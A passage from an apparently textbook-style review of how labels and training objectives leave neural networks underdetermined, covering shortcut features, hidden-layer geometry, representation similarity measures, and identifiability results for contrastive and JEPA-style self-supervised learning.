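They also applied it to detecting tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. They froze a trained network's representation and trained only new linear readouts. On images from new hospitals, an ordinary readout was 68.4% accurate, while the best of twelve readouts trained to differ from one another was 81.6% accurate. The representation evidently contained useful information that the ordinary readout didn't use, so a model that relies on a shortcut may still represent the better feature.

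If the method finds several accurate models that disagree on new inputs, the labels didn't determine which one to use. Failing to find them is only weak evidence that the labels did, because the penalties can make training harder or exclude some solutions. The models it finds may also fail to separate the features we care about. In the two-feature example, a linear model's input gradient is just its weights. The penalty is zero for the pair (1, 0) and (0, ⅓), which use one feature each, but it is also zero for the pair (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4), which fit perfectly and each mix the two features.

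The method also doesn't show which model to trust. The 81.6% figure depends on picking the best model using labelled images from the new hospitals, although Teney and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 would be enough. The best model for one set of new hospitals was typically not the best for another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a similar problem with choosing a lucky seed. It measures how often a computer can prove that small changes to an input won't alter a model's answer. On handwritten digits, models that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

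Heljakka and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully specify a task for a large model. Engineers can correct the failures that a stress test reveals, but other inputs may reveal more. They recommend measuring and reporting the differences between equally accurate models instead of trying to eliminate them.

### Larger datasets and pretraining

More data of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. A million examples with x₂ = 3x₁ allow the same perfect fits as one example, and the transformers that learned different rules for parentheses were trained on a million strings. Adding one example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 1 would force the weights to be (1, 0). Larger datasets therefore help when they include exceptions, such as animals that aren't on grass.

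Pretraining on varied data can supply some of these exceptions, but D'Amour and colleagues found mixed results. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test in the table, and pairs of BiT models disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 51% for pairs of ResNet-50 models. But the BiT models varied more than the ResNet-50 models when the contrast changed. The team also pretrained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences were. The models' scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. When the sentences mentioned professions, however, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

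More recent evidence suggests that pretraining reduces but doesn't remove the problem. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that networks relied less on shortcuts when their encoders had been trained on data without those shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images and found that even the best often relied on misleading correlations. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped the models handle unfamiliar correlations but somewhat reduced their overall performance. The 2026 proofs about shortcuts concern much simpler models, so they provide little evidence about whether the newest large models still make these mistakes.

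Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a test in which language models predicted students' grades from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Without examples, some models at first relied sensibly on study hours, but shifted towards sleep and stress as they reasoned for longer, and their predictions got worse. They did better when given examples of other students and their grades, which they used to look for the most similar students.

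## How networks with the same outputs can differ inside

Equally accurate models can rely on different features, and testing them on unusual inputs may reveal the difference. But if two networks give the same output for every possible input, no such test can distinguish them. Their hidden layers can still differ a great deal, even in which inputs they represent as similar.

### Stretching a hidden layer

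Consider a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions. The first grid of weights, W₁, turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the readout W₂ turns those into the output W₂h. Now take any invertible matrix G, multiply the hidden activations by it, and let the readout undo the change:

new first layer: GW₁
new readout: W₂G⁻¹

The output is W₂G⁻¹GW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x, so the function hasn't changed.

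Suppose the hidden layer has two units and G = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first unit's activation by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. A readout of (2, 1) becomes (0.2, 1).

| Photograph | Original activations | Activations after G | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 3 |
| Horse | (2, 1) | (20, 1) | 5 |
| Car | (1, 4) | (10, 4) | 6 |

In the original network, the dog is 1 unit from the horse and 3 from the car. After the stretch, it is 10 units from the horse and still 3 from the car, so the car is now its nearest neighbour. A linear probe can read the same variables from either layer, because it can divide by 10 just as the readout does. Linear identifiability allows this difference because it determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map.

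The example also works in many nonlinear networks. The common ReLU function sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so multiplying a unit's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. But a matrix that mixes the units by rotating the layer would generally change a ReLU network's outputs.

### What small weights and noise can settle

In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out every choice of weights that minimises the squared error of a two-layer linear network. They found that the hidden layer must carry the input directions that matter for the task, but it can apply any invertible linear transformation to them. It can also carry irrelevant directions, as long as the readout can cancel their effect. This allows so much freedom that, for a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they found an optimal network whose hidden activations,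 plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

The choice narrows if we also want the numbers in the network to be small. Consider a single hidden unit that has to turn an input of size x into an output of size y. Its activation is h = w₁x, and the readout must satisfy w₂h = y. There are two natural penalties:

- Minimising the weights, w₁² + w₂², gives w₁ = w₂ = √(y/x), so h = √(xy).
- Minimising the activation together with the readout weight, h² + w₂², gives h = w₂ = √y.

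Suppose two inputs of sizes 1 and 4 use separate hidden units and both need an output of 1. Penalizing the weights gives activations of 1 and 2, while penalizing the activations gives 1 and 1. In this example, input size affects the hidden geometry only under the weight penalty.

Braun and colleagues prove in general that, for each penalty, all optimal networks have the same distances and angles between their hidden activations, although the layer as a whole can rotate. In the hierarchy task, the activation penalty made items' hidden activations more similar the closer the items were in the hierarchy. With the weight penalty, the activations also reflected chance similarities between the random input vectors.

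They then asked what advantage such networks might have. Lower test error can't be the answer, since two networks with the same function make the same errors on new inputs. For the same reason, noise in the inputs harms both equally. Noise in the weights is different. An error in the readout weight is multiplied by the activation h, and an error in the first weight passes through w₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage grows with

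h² + w₂²

which is the quantity that the activation penalty minimises. For an output of 1, a unit with h = 1 and w₂ = 1 has a total of 2. Stretching the activation to 10 and shrinking the readout weight to 0.1 raises the total to 100.01. Robustness to noise in the weights therefore favours one particular hidden geometry, even though the outputs without noise are identical.

The theorems cover linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. They altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In a stricter test, they changed the hidden layer while preserving the exact outputs, not just the predicted classes, for example by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding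 units that the readout ignored. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in these networks than in the originals.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an arbitrary internal geometry, because weight decay and small starting weights both steer it towards solutions with small weights. Because of these inductive biases, the geometry depends on how the network was trained as well as on the function it learned.

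### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel shows its entire input-output behaviour, and plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel gives a picture of what that unit computes.

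One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, visitors chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. One line of descent led to a skull. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered form and replaced its weights with random ones. They then used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull's pixels, and the resulting picture looks the same as the original.

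The hidden units of the two networks have very different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and many units have irregular patterns that barely resemble a skull.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained networks usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

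They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network repeat the same computation, for instance once for each half of a face, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

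The trained network still seems less orderly than the evolved one when examined in other coordinates. A rotation of its hidden layers could hide order from anyone looking at single units, so Kumar and colleagues also looked at the principal components of each layer, which were only slightly more organised than the units. They then changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't favour any coordinate system. The trained network's skull image still lost its structure, while the evolved network's skull still changed in sensible ways.

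A stronger objection is that the two networks had different training signals. The trained network received the pixels of one skull, which contain no information about how skulls vary. Many human choices shaped the evolved network. The algorithm also altered weights in every generation, so networks were more likely to have descendants if altering their weights produced attractive pictures. The weight test measures much the same property. The pixel loss did not reward it, just as an ordinary loss does not reward robustness to noise in the weights.

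Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of learning. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, long before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures built on it. They also cite a 2011 experiment that used the same kind of evolution with a fixed target picture and no human visitors. It produced larger networks than Picbreeder had for the same pictures, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

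### From one picture to large models

Three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) are a narrow basis for conclusions about language models. A network that draws one skull has room to store its two halves separately, but one that had to draw millions of different faces would need much less capacity if it computed their shared structure once. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this by training on many skulls, but leave the experiment for future work.

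Their evidence from language models comes mostly from outputs. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 answers both correctly. It might have one procedure for addition or several that all work, and we can't determine which from its correct answers.

Later papers suggest that the outcome depends on the training conditions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds orderly solutions for Picbreeder pictures only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes encouraging such solutions with an additional loss based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

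Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that minimising prediction error systematically produces fractured representations, because later computation can compensate for changes in the encoder. But this freedom to change the encoder, like the freedom to choose G, shows only that fractured representations are possible, not that training tends to produce them.

We also have reason to expect the opposite in large models. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data made of independent parts and calls a representation factored if each part has its own set of directions, at right angles to those of the other parts. With ten parts that have three states each, representing every combination separately takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 dimensions, while a factored representation needs two dimensions per part, or 20 in total. Limited width therefore strongly favors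 factored representations, at least when the parts are independent.

Finding that two tasks use the same components of a language model doesn't show that they use the same procedure. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits, the sets of components that a model needs for a task. Circuits made of large components overlapped even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the reasoning benchmark ARC, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks.

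### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Researchers usually compare two networks by running both on the same inputs and computing a similarity score from their activations. Each similarity measure ignores some differences between the activations. The table shows the scores from five common measures when the activations for the dog, horse and car before the stretch by G are compared with those after it. Identical layers would score 1 on all five.

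| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Whether a linear map turns one layer into the other | 1 |
| Procrustes | The layers after the best rotation or reflection | 0.71 |
| Shared neighbours | How many photographs keep the same nearest neighbour | 0.67 |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The rank order of distances between photographs | 0.50 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Dot products between activations, with the average activation subtracted | 0.43 |

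The right score depends on the question. Linear regression is appropriate for testing whether the same linear probes would work on both layers, but misleading for testing whether both networks place the same photographs close together. None of these scores measures whether the networks compute the same function, since these two have identical outputs. A high score doesn't imply a shared function either. Braun and colleagues found that layers carrying many irrelevant input directions could predict the activations of networks with quite different functions.

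Scores based on distance also give more weight to features with large variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to report an easy feature and a hard one, and the easy feature had large variance. By RSA, this network looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Someone relying on the score could conclude that the network had barely learned the hard feature, even though it reported that feature without errors.

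In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features were less similar to one another than to networks that were trained on easy features and couldn't do the hard tasks. This is partly because a nonlinear feature has several natural representations. For example, networks that detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on can have hidden units that separate the input cases differently. These solutions discard different information, so no linear map can turn one into another. A low similarity score can therefore mean that two networks perform the same task in different ways.

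### Do independently trained networks converge?

Despite this freedom, separately trained networks often have similar representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. Under this hypothesis, the models may be approaching a shared representation of the world, though researchers disagree about what that representation is (*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026).

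*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are wider or deeper. Greater width can raise linear CKA, which is about 0.5 for two layers of unrelated random numbers when each layer has as many units as there are test images. Greater depth can raise the score because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by coincidence.

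To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image went with which text and recalculated the best match each time. They then subtracted a threshold τ, which the shuffled scores rarely exceed, and rescaled:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but they found little evidence that the overall geometry converges and no agreement on the distances between neighbours.

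Researchers still dispute whether the overall geometry converges. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the geometry might still be converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shared neighbours depend only on which inputs are closest, while CKA also depends on magnitudes. In the example with G, a single stretch affected the two scores differently.

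Comparisons between vision networks show more directly how much of this freedom appears in trained networks. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared convolutional networks that differed in their random starting weights. Rotations aligned their layers almost as well as arbitrary linear maps did, so these networks rarely differed by a large stretch like G. Even individual units tended to have counterparts in the other network. In ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the unit-by-unit match ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers. Randomly rotating one network's activations lowered that range to 0.15–0.58, whereas it should have made no difference if training favored no particular coordinates. Vision transformers showed no comparable preference for particular coordinates.

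The match was best in early layers, and nearly all of it appeared in the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues take this to mean that the images and the architecture drive the agreement more than the final solution does. But one pass through ImageNet includes more than a million labels, so early agreement doesn't rule out an effect of the labels.

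Labels do seem to affect how similar networks are inside. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that networks were generally more similar when their training data or their tasks overlapped, and most similar when both did. In one experiment, every network saw the same images of coloured shapes and digits, and only the labels differed. One pair of networks had no task in common, since one learned shapes and the other digits, while both networks in another pair learned colour, shape and digit. But the number of classes also rose from about ten to 800, so finer labels might explain some of the increase in similarity.

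Agreement between networks doesn't count against fracture, since two networks could both compute the halves of a face separately and still have similar activations. Nor does it show that their representations are accurate. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of two-layer linear networks on separate datasets generated by the same rule plus random noise. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise and α the number of training examples per input dimension. When α is above 1, the correlation between the directions that the two hidden layers represent is

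S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

A similar formula applies below 1. The table gives some values.

| Examples per input dimension, α | Correlation when S = 1 | Correlation when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Agreement between the networks disappears at α = 1, where each network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise. The data hardly vary along some input directions at that point, so fitting the noise requires large weights on those directions. These weights differ between networks because each network has different noise to fit. With more examples, the noise averages out.

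Umar and Laio found the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Wrong labels reduced agreement between the networks, and agreement dipped near the point where the networks could only just fit their training data. In the linear networks with plenty of data, less noise led to closer agreement even when the test error was the same.

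## What self-supervised learning on images determines

A label such as "animal" leaves most of a photograph's contents undetermined. Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the photograph itself. However many there are, unlabelled photographs alone can't guarantee that a network recovers all the latent variables behind an image, including pose and coat colour.

### Why photographs alone are not enough

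Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) is the task of recovering independent latent variables from data that mix them, where the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this task has no unique solution without further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a version that rules out even approximate separation. For any two or more independent latents, infinitely many other sets of latents have the same distribution and explain the images equally well, although each new latent depends on all the old ones.

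Gaussian latents make this easy to see. Suppose an animal's pose p and the lighting b are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (p + b)/√2
v = (p − b)/√2

The joint density of p and b depends only on p² + b², which equals u² + v², so u and v are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. We can therefore treat u and v as the true latents and define a new generator that undoes the rotation and then applies g. It produces the same photographs with the same frequencies, so we can't tell from any amount of data which description is correct. The same argument holds for any other angle. For latents with other distributions, we can convert each one to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back.

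Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to put each latent in its own unit. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

A rotation does little harm if we only want to train linear probes, because they can undo it. The theorem also allows nonlinear scrambling, which is a larger problem.

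### Time, context and pairs

Recovery becomes possible when the data have more structure than a set of separate photographs. Suppose the photographs are frames of a video, and the correlation between one frame and the next is 0.9 for pose and 0.5 for lighting. The correlation for the mixture u is then 0.7, so we can identify pose as the combination that changes most slowly. If pose and lighting changed at the same rate, every rotation of them would also change at that rate, and the ambiguity would return.

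An auxiliary variable can also help distinguish p and b from u and v. Suppose we know which photographs were taken outdoors, where lighting has a variance of 4 and pose still has a variance of 1. Outdoors, u and v have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent, while p and b still are. Theorems for nonlinear mixing need stronger versions of these conditions.

Still photographs usually come without either kind of information, so engineers create structure by making two versions, or views, of each one.

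### Contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, a program makes two views of a photograph, for example by cropping it at random and altering its colours. The encoder f turns each view into a vector of fixed length. Training then makes the two vectors similar to each other and dissimilar to the vectors for M other photographs. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ)) ]

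where x and x̃ are the two views, the xᵢ are the other photographs, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. This is the logarithmic loss for a classifier that has to pick out the matching view. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to the matching view and similarities of 0.1 and 0 to two other photographs, the correct choice has a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. An encoder that gave every photograph the same vector could only guess, with a loss of 1.10.

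Choosing among 4,096 candidates provides at most 12 bits, only slightly more than an ImageNet label and far fewer than the millions LeCun estimated for self-supervised learning. Under suitable assumptions, this signal is still enough to determine every latent variable.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove this by working out what the best encoder matches as M grows without limit. Let z and z̃ be the latents of the two views, and let h(z) be the encoder's output for a view with latents z. The loss then compares the true distribution of z̃ given z with a distribution proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), and it is lowest when the two are equal. If the true distribution is von Mises–Fisher, the bell curve on a sphere from the classifier theorem, equality requires

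h(z)·h(z̃)/τ = κ z·z̃

The encoder must therefore preserve the angles between latents. Apart from changes of scale, only rotations and reflections do that, so the encoder recovers all the latents up to a rotation or reflection.

The theorem assumes that the latents are spread evenly over a sphere, that different latents never produce the same image, and that the second view's latents scatter around the first's equally in every direction. It also assumes that the encoder is flexible enough to reach the exact optimum.

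In simulations with ten latents, a linear map from the encoder's output explained 99.4% of the variation in the latents when the assumptions held, and at least 98.1% in eleven settings that broke them. A linear map from the raw observations explained only 62% to 68%. Recovery failed when the latents of the whole dataset were more tightly clustered than those of two views of a single image, because another image could then resemble the first view as closely as the second view did.

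More importantly, real augmentations such as cropping and recolouring can change some latents completely and leave others unchanged, whereas in the theorem the views differ slightly in every latent.

### Augmentation as a hidden label

Suppose the program gives each view random colours. Two views of one photograph then agree on shape but, on average, not on colour. If colour accounts for 30% of the squared length of the encoder's vector and shape for the rest, the views' average similarity is 0.7, and removing colour from the vector raises it to 1. Colour doesn't help distinguish the photograph from others either, since their colours are random too. The objective therefore rewards discarding colour, even without labels.

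von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turn this into a theorem. They call the latents that stay the same between views content, and those that can change style. The encoder minimises

average ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − entropy of f(x)

where the entropy term rewards outputs that are spread out. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are many other photographs. Every smooth encoder that reaches the minimum represents all of the content and nothing else. The proof requires that each style latent sometimes changes and that the encoder has as many outputs as there are content latents. It allows latents to depend on one another, as they do in real scenes, but the encoder may represent content in any invertible form, however nonlinear.

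Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared augmentations by training a ResNet-18 with each one on rendered images of seven kinds of object under coloured lights. The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the kind of object (guessing would give about 0.14) and the fraction of variation in the other latents that a nonlinear probe explained.

| Difference between views | Kind of object | Object position | Object colour | Background colour |
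|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

When the two views were made only by taking small crops, the network could match them by background colour, and it learned essentially nothing else. Distorting the colours as well removed this shortcut, and the network then represented the kind of object perfectly.

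The theorem doesn't fully predict these results. The kind of object never changes between views, so it should count as content in every row. The classifier scored 1.00 every time when the researchers changed latents directly and rendered the scene again, but distorting a finished image can change several latents together or create images that the renderer would never produce.

Crops and colour distortion are popular augmentations because they suit object recognition. Sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones would require different augmentations. The choice of augmentation therefore brings in outside knowledge, as CLIP did for the coarse labels. The theorem covers only the layer whose outputs the loss compares, so earlier layers may still represent colour.

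### Predicting what is hidden

In masked reconstruction, a program hides some patches of a photograph, and the network predicts their pixels from the visible ones. This method needs no colour distortion. A constant representation does badly at the task because it gives the same prediction for every photograph. But the network also has to predict the irrelevant detail that LeCun wanted networks to be able to drop.

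Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. With x as the visible view, x̃ as the target view and P as a small predictor network, the loss is

‖P(f(x)) − f(x̃)‖²

The encoder now computes both the predictor's input and its target, which makes a trivial solution possible. If f and P output zero for every photograph, the loss is zero but the representation is useless, a failure researchers call collapse. Even without collapse, the loss doesn't fully determine the representation. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if the loss is zero, we can multiply the representation by any invertible matrix and adjust the predictor to keep the loss at zero, much as a readout can undo a stretch of a hidden layer.

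Many systems avoid collapse by computing the target with a second network, the teacher. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, in which the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's and gradients pass only through the student. The system also subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs so that one constant answer can't dominate.

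The choice of target matters here as much as the choice of augmentation in contrastive learning. Fu and colleagues forced the mask to cover object boundaries, which are harder to guess from neighbouring patches than flat regions are. With the usual target, this didn't help. A linear probe estimated depth accurately for 81.2% of pixels, compared with 81.4% for ordinary masking. When the student also had to predict the position and direction of the boundaries, the share rose to 84.7%.

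Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, criticise the usual safeguards as fragile and poorly understood. Their method drops the teacher and adds a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the encoder's outputs towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. SIGReg projects a batch of outputs onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard bell curve, so constant outputs get a large penalty. They chose this target by working out which distribution of outputs would best serve a linear probe whose task is unknown in advance. If the spread differs between directions, a regularised probe does worse on at least one task than it would with equal spread.

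### When LeJEPA recovers the latents

Requiring a representation to be Gaussian prevents collapse but still allows the representation to be scrambled. For example, suppose we rotate each point in a round Gaussian cloud about the centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This twists straight lines through the centre into spirals but leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

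Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that matching the two views rules this out if the latents are independent Gaussians and the views are related by

z̃ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

Every latent then has the same correlation ρ between views. Suppose the encoder has as many outputs as latents, and its outputs have exactly the target distribution. Its loss is lowest only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

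The proof splits each output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, whose correlations between views are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. With ρ = 0.9, a linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while an output whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. For an output with variance 1, the loss is twice the difference between 1 and its correlation, so the quadratic part raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.29. Any nonlinear part raises the loss in this way, so minimizing it leaves only a rotation undetermined.

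Klindt and colleagues also prove that only Gaussian latents give this guarantee when the latents are independent, the noise is additive and both views have the same distribution. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from the representation explained more than 99.9% of the variation in up to 2,048 latents.

Results were less favourable for images of a two-jointed robot arm, where the linear fit reached 95% when the joint angles were random Gaussian samples, but at most 50% when they came from a controller carrying out tasks. The controller's data violated several assumptions at once, including that the latents change at equal rates. If one latent has a correlation of 0.99 between views and another has 0.9, the square of the slower latent still has a correlation of 0.98. An encoder that only needs uncorrelated outputs can therefore do better by representing the slower latent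 and its square than by representing the faster one. The data fit this pattern, since with pairs of adjacent frames the representation recovered 71% of the variation in the slower joint's angle and none of the other's.

The target must also suit the shape of the latent space. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for latents spread evenly over a sphere, such as viewing directions, when the target is the same sphere. In its experiments, a Gaussian target distorted these latents. Nobody knows the right shape for the latents of ordinary photographs.

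LeJEPA also probably doesn't reach its own target of isotropic Gaussian outputs. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, constructed batches of 256 outputs that had 64 dimensions but varied along only 32. SIGReg's test accepted 90% of these batches as Gaussian. Checking more random directions didn't help, although larger batches did. In trained LeJEPA encoders, ambiguous images had shorter vectors than typical ones. This can't happen in an isotropic Gaussian, because length and direction are independent.

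Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with penalties that control lengths and directions more strictly. Accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet rose from 78.9% to 81.0%, but only to 80.0% when they also enforced independence between length and direction. The recovery theorem requires that independence, so LeJEPA's good benchmark results are weak evidence that it recovers latents in the way the theorem describes.

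Even if every assumption held, the rotation would remain, so pose and lighting could still share units. *SplitJEPA* (2026) notes that the rotation can also mix latents that change between views with latents that don't. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters for control: a robot that adjusts one unit to move a cup may also move a nearby knife. No test of the latents' distribution can detect the rotation, so they look at which observed variables each latent affects. Suppose one latent affects the first and second variables and another affects the second and third, which makes four dependencies. Each mixture of the two latents affects all three variables, which makes six. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies therefore recovers the individual latents, provided that no two affect exactly the same variables and that effects don't cancel. The first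 condition is hard to meet when the observed variables are pixels, because an object that can appear anywhere affects every pixel, and so does the lighting.

### How trained vision models compare

Dense tasks, which require a prediction for every part of an image, test whether a representation keeps spatial detail. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, a linear probe made these predictions from each encoder's patch representations. The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes. The depth score is the typical error in metres, so lower is better.

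| Model | Main training signal | Parameters | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Depth error (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 7 billion | 55.9 | 0.309 |
| LingBot-Vision | Images | 1 billion | 53.5 | 0.296 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Video | 2 billion | 47.9 | 0.307 |
| Web-DINO | Images | 7 billion | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | 1 billion | 24.4 | 0.642 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 1 billion | 42.7 | 0.494 |
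| PEcore | Captions | 2 billion | 38.9 | 0.590 |

The best self-supervised models perform much better than the caption-trained ones, which learn in the same way as CLIP. We can think of the caption as a second view of the photograph. The caption "A dog on a lawn" fits wherever the dog is standing, so position is style, and the objective does little to make the model keep it. *FineViT* (2026) notes that SigLIP 2's training also includes masked prediction and a teacher, so its results don't isolate the effect of captions.

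But self-supervision doesn't guarantee good dense features. Web-DINO only ties with SigLIP 2 on segmentation, and V-JEPA 2 does worse than both caption-trained models. The models also differ in size, data and architecture, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training signal. Fu and colleagues used images from ADE20K and NYUv2 as queries when selecting LingBot-Vision's training photographs, which may have helped the model on those two benchmarks.

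Neither Fu and colleagues nor *DINOv3* (2025) tested label-supervised encoders on these dense tasks. *DeFM* (2026) reports that features from supervised classification often transfer less well to these tasks.

Classification accuracy distinguishes the training signals much less clearly. With a linear classifier on ImageNet, DINOv3 scores 0.7 to 0.9 points below SigLIP 2 and PEcore on the standard validation images, and about the same as them on two other test sets, one with cleaner labels and one with new photographs. A 22-billion-parameter network trained on billions of labelled images reached 89.5%, though under a different test procedure. LeJEPA reached 79% after training only on ImageNet's photographs, without their labels.

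In long self-supervised training runs, classification and other image-level scores can keep rising while the patch representations deteriorate and lose spatial detail, which Fu and colleagues describe as a known problem. To correct this, the DINOv3 team added a training stage that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network. LingBot-Vision's training includes the same stage.

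## What predicting text and video determines

Text and video are sequences, so a network can learn from them by predicting what comes next. As with a classifier, a perfect fit requires every probability to be correct, but here the correct probabilities can depend on something much earlier in the sequence.

### What a perfect predictor has to remember

A perfect predictor has to distinguish two histories if they lead to different probabilities for what follows, and can treat them as the same otherwise. In a sequence of fair coin tosses, for example, every history leads to the same probabilities, so the predictor doesn't need to store any past tosses.

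Suppose a town's weather is either sunny or rainy, and each day has a 90% chance of matching the day before. We never see the weather itself, only a daily report that is right 80% of the time. Before any reports, the chance of sun is 0.5. If the first report is "sunny", the chance that the day really was sunny becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

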